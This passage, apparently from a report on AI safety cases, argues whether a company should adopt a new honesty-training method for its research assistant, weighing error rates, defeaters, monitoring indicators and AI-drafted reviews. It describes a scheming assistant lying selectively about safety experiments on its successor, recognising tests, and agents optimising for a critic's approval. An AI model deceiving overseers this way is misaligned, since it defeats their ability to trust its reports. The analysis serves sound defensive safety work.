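Without a theory of why the method works, nobody can say which models it should work on. Using results on the small model to argue that the method works on the assistant would require a "something missing here" placeholder where the theory should be. The company avoids this inference by testing the assistant itself. This solves the problem for the version tested, but the result does not carry over to the next version.

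The strongest defeater is that the test tasks took up to four hours, but staff also want to use the assistant for projects that last several days, where it has more failures to hide and more time to hide them. The company tries the assistant on 150 long projects and finds misstatements in three, or 2%. The true rate could be as high as 5.2%, so the defeater stands and the company limits the assistant to tasks of up to four hours.

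Someone has to record this decision so that a later team does not quietly remove the limit. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a form for the purpose. They reviewed 46 papers, identified 16 things that a record of a defeater should include, and grouped them under six questions. So far they have tried the cards on two case studies and have not tested them with users. A card for this defeater might look like this:

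| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Tests on short tasks may miss deception in long projects. |
| When? | The reviewer raised it before internal use of this version. |
| Who? | A researcher from another team found it, without help from AI. |
| Where? | It affects sub-claim 4, for tasks longer than four hours. |
| Why? | The assistant misstated its work in 3 of 150 long projects. |
| How? | The company limits tasks to four hours. Staff might still split a long project into short tasks, so the company reopens the case if logs show this happening. |

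### Sub-claim 5: it does no unmeasured harm

Nobody could establish this claim as worded, because it covers harms that nobody has thought to measure. The company can show only that the method does no serious harm of the kinds on a list.

The company sets a maximum loss of 3 points in instruction-following and tests the old and new versions on 1,800 prompts each. The new version scores 0.5 points higher, with a margin of error of 3 points, so any loss is at most 2.5 points. The company also checks that the assistant does not refuse more harmless requests and that its monitors still recognise old records of misbehaviour.

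Other safety faults belong on the list too. In Chen and colleagues' joint search on a 32-billion-parameter model, 135 of 340 submissions made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, though usually only slightly. Only two submissions showed a statistically clear decline on any of the ten safety measures.

The strongest defeater is that the list may be incomplete. Completeness is one of the extra conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to state, and no number of further tests would fully support it. The company therefore accepts this as a residual doubt and limits the damage if the list does turn out to be incomplete. It gives the new version to 5% of staff for the first two weeks, keeps the old weights ready, and does not use the new method as a reason to relax any existing safeguard.

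If an unlisted harm appears, the company should go back to the old version, add the harm to the list and test the method again. It should also check whether any other methods it has adopted cause the same harm.

### Sub-claim 6: remaining errors are tolerable, and someone would notice them

If the rate of false reports is at its upper limit of 0.46%, the assistant would produce about 28 among the 6,000 reports it writes in 90 days. The program that compares reports with logs caught 90% of planted misstatements in a trial, so it would miss about three of the 28. A false report might waste a few days of a researcher's time, which the company can tolerate.

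The strongest defeater is that the false reports may not be random. If the assistant is scheming, it could report honestly on thousands of routine experiments and lie about the few that test whether its successor is safe. Three undetected lies about those tests could do far more damage than 28 false reports about training speed. The first five sub-claims don't rule out this selective lying.

The company cannot dismiss this defeater, so it lets staff use a report from the assistant as evidence in a safety decision only after a person has rerun the experiment. It also keeps its full monitoring and containment, so protection against scheming rests on a control argument and not on the new method.

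The error rate may also change after the case is written. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for a case that people keep updating while the system is in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how this works for autonomous vehicles. The UL 4600 standard requires manufacturers to track safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal a violation of a claim in the safety case.

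One indicator for the assistant is the number of misstatements the program catches each month. The company decides to reopen the case if there are nine or more. If the true error rate stays at 0.2%, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 1%. If the rate rises to 1%, the chance of an alarm is 99%. A rate exactly at the 0.5% limit would trigger an alarm only about half the time, so the company also looks at the total over three months.

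A low count could mean the assistant is honest or the program has stopped working. The company therefore plants new misstatements every month and reopens the case if the program catches fewer than 80% of them. It also reopens the case if the error rate is clearly higher in real use than in the test, because that could mean the assistant recognises tests.

The same paper notes that many researchers have worked on such monitors, but nobody had explicitly argued why they keep a safety case valid. The company has to make that argument for its own indicators. The argument is fairly simple for routine misstatements, because the indicator measures nearly the same thing as the top claim, but it is much weaker for deception that never contradicts a log.

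### 1,600 methods and 64,000 hours

Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 1,600 methods. If each method needed a safety case that took 40 hours, the total would be 64,000 hours, or a year's work for about 36 people. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the work would cost $9.6 million.

Most of those methods do not need a case, because nobody will use them. Suppose the company adopts ten, and that showing the loop itself to be trustworthy takes 600 hours. The work then depends on how the company organises the cases:

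| Approach | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A short case for every method | 1,600 × 40 | 64,000 |
| A full, separate case for each adopted method | 10 × (600 + 40) | 6,400 |
| One case for the loop and a short case for each adopted method | 600 + 10 × 40 | 1,000 |

The last approach is a modular case. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest developing a general account of, say, what makes testing sound separately from any one case, so that reviewers can check it once and others can reuse it. Gohar and colleagues give the example of drones, where regulators could certify the aircraft, the pilot and the flying conditions separately.

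The loop's case would cover how the company isolates test data, records attempts, detects cheating and calculates scores. A short case could reuse it for most of sub-claim 1 and for the record of attempts needed in sub-claim 3. The other sub-claims depend on the method, model and use, so each short case has to argue them separately.

Sharing the loop's case saves time, but one mistake in it would affect all ten methods. It therefore deserves more careful review than any single short case, and some methods must not inherit it at all:

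- **Methods from a more capable agent.** A new agent may cheat in ways that the planted cheats did not represent.
- **Methods from a search outside the stated limits.** This includes runs with more attempts or more detailed feedback than the loop's case allows.
- **Methods that change the loop.** If agents invent a new evaluator or cheating monitor, the loop's case cannot vouch for it, because that case depends on those parts working.
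- **Methods for training the loop's own agents or reviewers.** A flaw in the method could weaken the checks that are supposed to find it.
- **Methods for a fault that the loop's checks have not covered.** A monitor that finds cheating on short question-and-answer benchmarks may miss it in projects that last for days.
- **Methods from a run with a cheat that the monitor missed.** These have to wait until someone has found out why.

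### Language models as authors and critics

The company could reduce even the 1,000 hours by having a language model draft the cases and look for defeaters. Safety engineers have tested both uses, mostly on ordinary engineered systems.

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write 70 cases to show that a wildfire-monitoring system met the EU's cybersecurity rules. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 referred to a document or other source. The researchers think a company could use the other 49 to find gaps in its documentation. They also point out that this count measures whether readers can trace the evidence, not whether it is correct.

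The 307 references came from only 42 sources, so each source appeared about seven times on average. A reader of 70 well-referenced cases could easily overestimate how much independent evidence they contain.

Language models can also produce useful objections. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Lutz and their co-authors gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two cases, one for the machine that protects the Large Hadron Collider and the other for a drone's battery. Human analysts had already written 123 objections, or defeaters. The model fully identified more than half of them and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five reasonable new ones for the drone, including that the drone might use extra power to dodge attacks by birds.

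The model did worst on defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption. For example, it missed the possibility that the collider's safety system was monitoring the wrong signal. This is a serious weakness, because Boeing's mistake with the 787 battery was also an unstated assumption.

Generating objections is easier than deciding which ones matter. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two experts' ratings of 171 defeaters written by a language model. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

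The lowest value exaggerates the experts' disagreement. They gave the same rating to 42 of 75 explanations, but both used the top rating so often that chance alone would have produced about 43 matches. Still, the ratings give a developer little basis for trusting one expert's decision to dismiss a defeater. Rohlinger and colleagues propose automating the ratings with a classifier trained on defeaters the experts agreed on. That would make the ratings more consistent but not necessarily correct, because the experts may have agreed on wrong ratings.

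In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had four language models review four published cases, producing 960 reviews. The reviews identified some real gaps, such as the lack of an argument that a drug pump would not deliver an overdose, but they also referred to parts of a case that did not exist. Agreement between the models' ratings was close to chance, with kappa values from −0.16 to 0.15. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews.

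These studies used older or smaller models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so current models may well do better. None concerned an alignment method or tested what happens when the author of a case has a reason to hide a flaw.

### When AI drafting undermines independence

Buhl and colleagues describe a review process in which the developer writes the case and a separate reviewer checks it before decision-makers see it. A model can help draft the case without weakening this review by finding log files, checking that references exist and putting arguments into a standard format, as long as people can verify the result.

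If the same model, or a closely related one, invents the method, writes the safety case and criticises it, the criticism is less independent because the same flaws may go unnoticed at each step. Using the newly trained assistant as a reviewer would be worse, because the company would be relying on the assistant's honesty, which the case is supposed to establish.

Repeated revision can also make an independent critic less useful. If an agent rewrites a case until an AI critic has no more objections, the agent is optimising for the critic's approval. The company should limit the number of revisions and give the final version to a critic not involved in them.

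The model's choice of evidence is harder to notice. A reviewer who reads only the documents a model selected may write an independent opinion based on only one side of the evidence. Reviewers therefore need access to all the records, including failed attempts, and should list defeaters themselves before they see the model's list.

Using AI to attack a safety case is safer than using it to defend one. If a model raises a bad objection, someone wastes an hour on it, but if it wrongly dismisses a good one, the flaw may reach the deployed system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a "countercase", which argues for the opposite of the top claim. A model from another company could draft one arguing that the assistant misstates its work in more than 1 in 200 reports. People should still decide which of its objections are valid.

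Some checks do not need a language model's judgement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a logical reasoning engine to analyse cases written in the Assurance 2.0 style. Such software is unlikely to share a language model's blind spots, but it cannot determine whether a test of deception measures deception.

### Adopt, restrict or keep as research

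The company has three options. It could adopt the method fully, letting staff use the newly trained assistant for projects of any length and counting the assistant's reports as evidence in safety decisions. It could restrict the method, using the assistant only within the limits of the safety case. Or it could keep the method as research, continuing to study it without giving staff a model trained with it.

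The evidence does not support full adoption. The error rate in long projects could be ten times the limit, and the company has no good evidence about whether the assistant would lie selectively about safety experiments.

The first three sub-claims held up, and in short tasks the rate of misstatements fell from 3% to 0.2%. If any of the three had failed, the company would have had no reliable evidence of an improvement, and keeping the method as research would have been right. The old version of the assistant is already in use and misstates its work more often, so refusing to replace it would also have a downside.

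Counting defeaters would not settle the decision. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and others to express confidence as the number of resolved defeaters and the total, which here would be 4|6. The company dismissed three of the strongest defeaters and removed a fourth by limiting task length. The two that remain are an unlisted harm and selective lying, but the score would be the same if they were trivial.

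The illustrative case therefore supports restricting the method. For 90 days, staff may use the new version for sandboxed tasks of up to four hours, starting with 5% of them. A person must rerun any experiment that matters for a safety decision, and all existing monitoring stays in place. During that time, the company should study long projects first, because it can measure the error rate on them directly and staff want to use the assistant for them. To apply the method to the next version of the assistant, the company must write a new short case, but it can reuse the loop's case if none of the exceptions applies.
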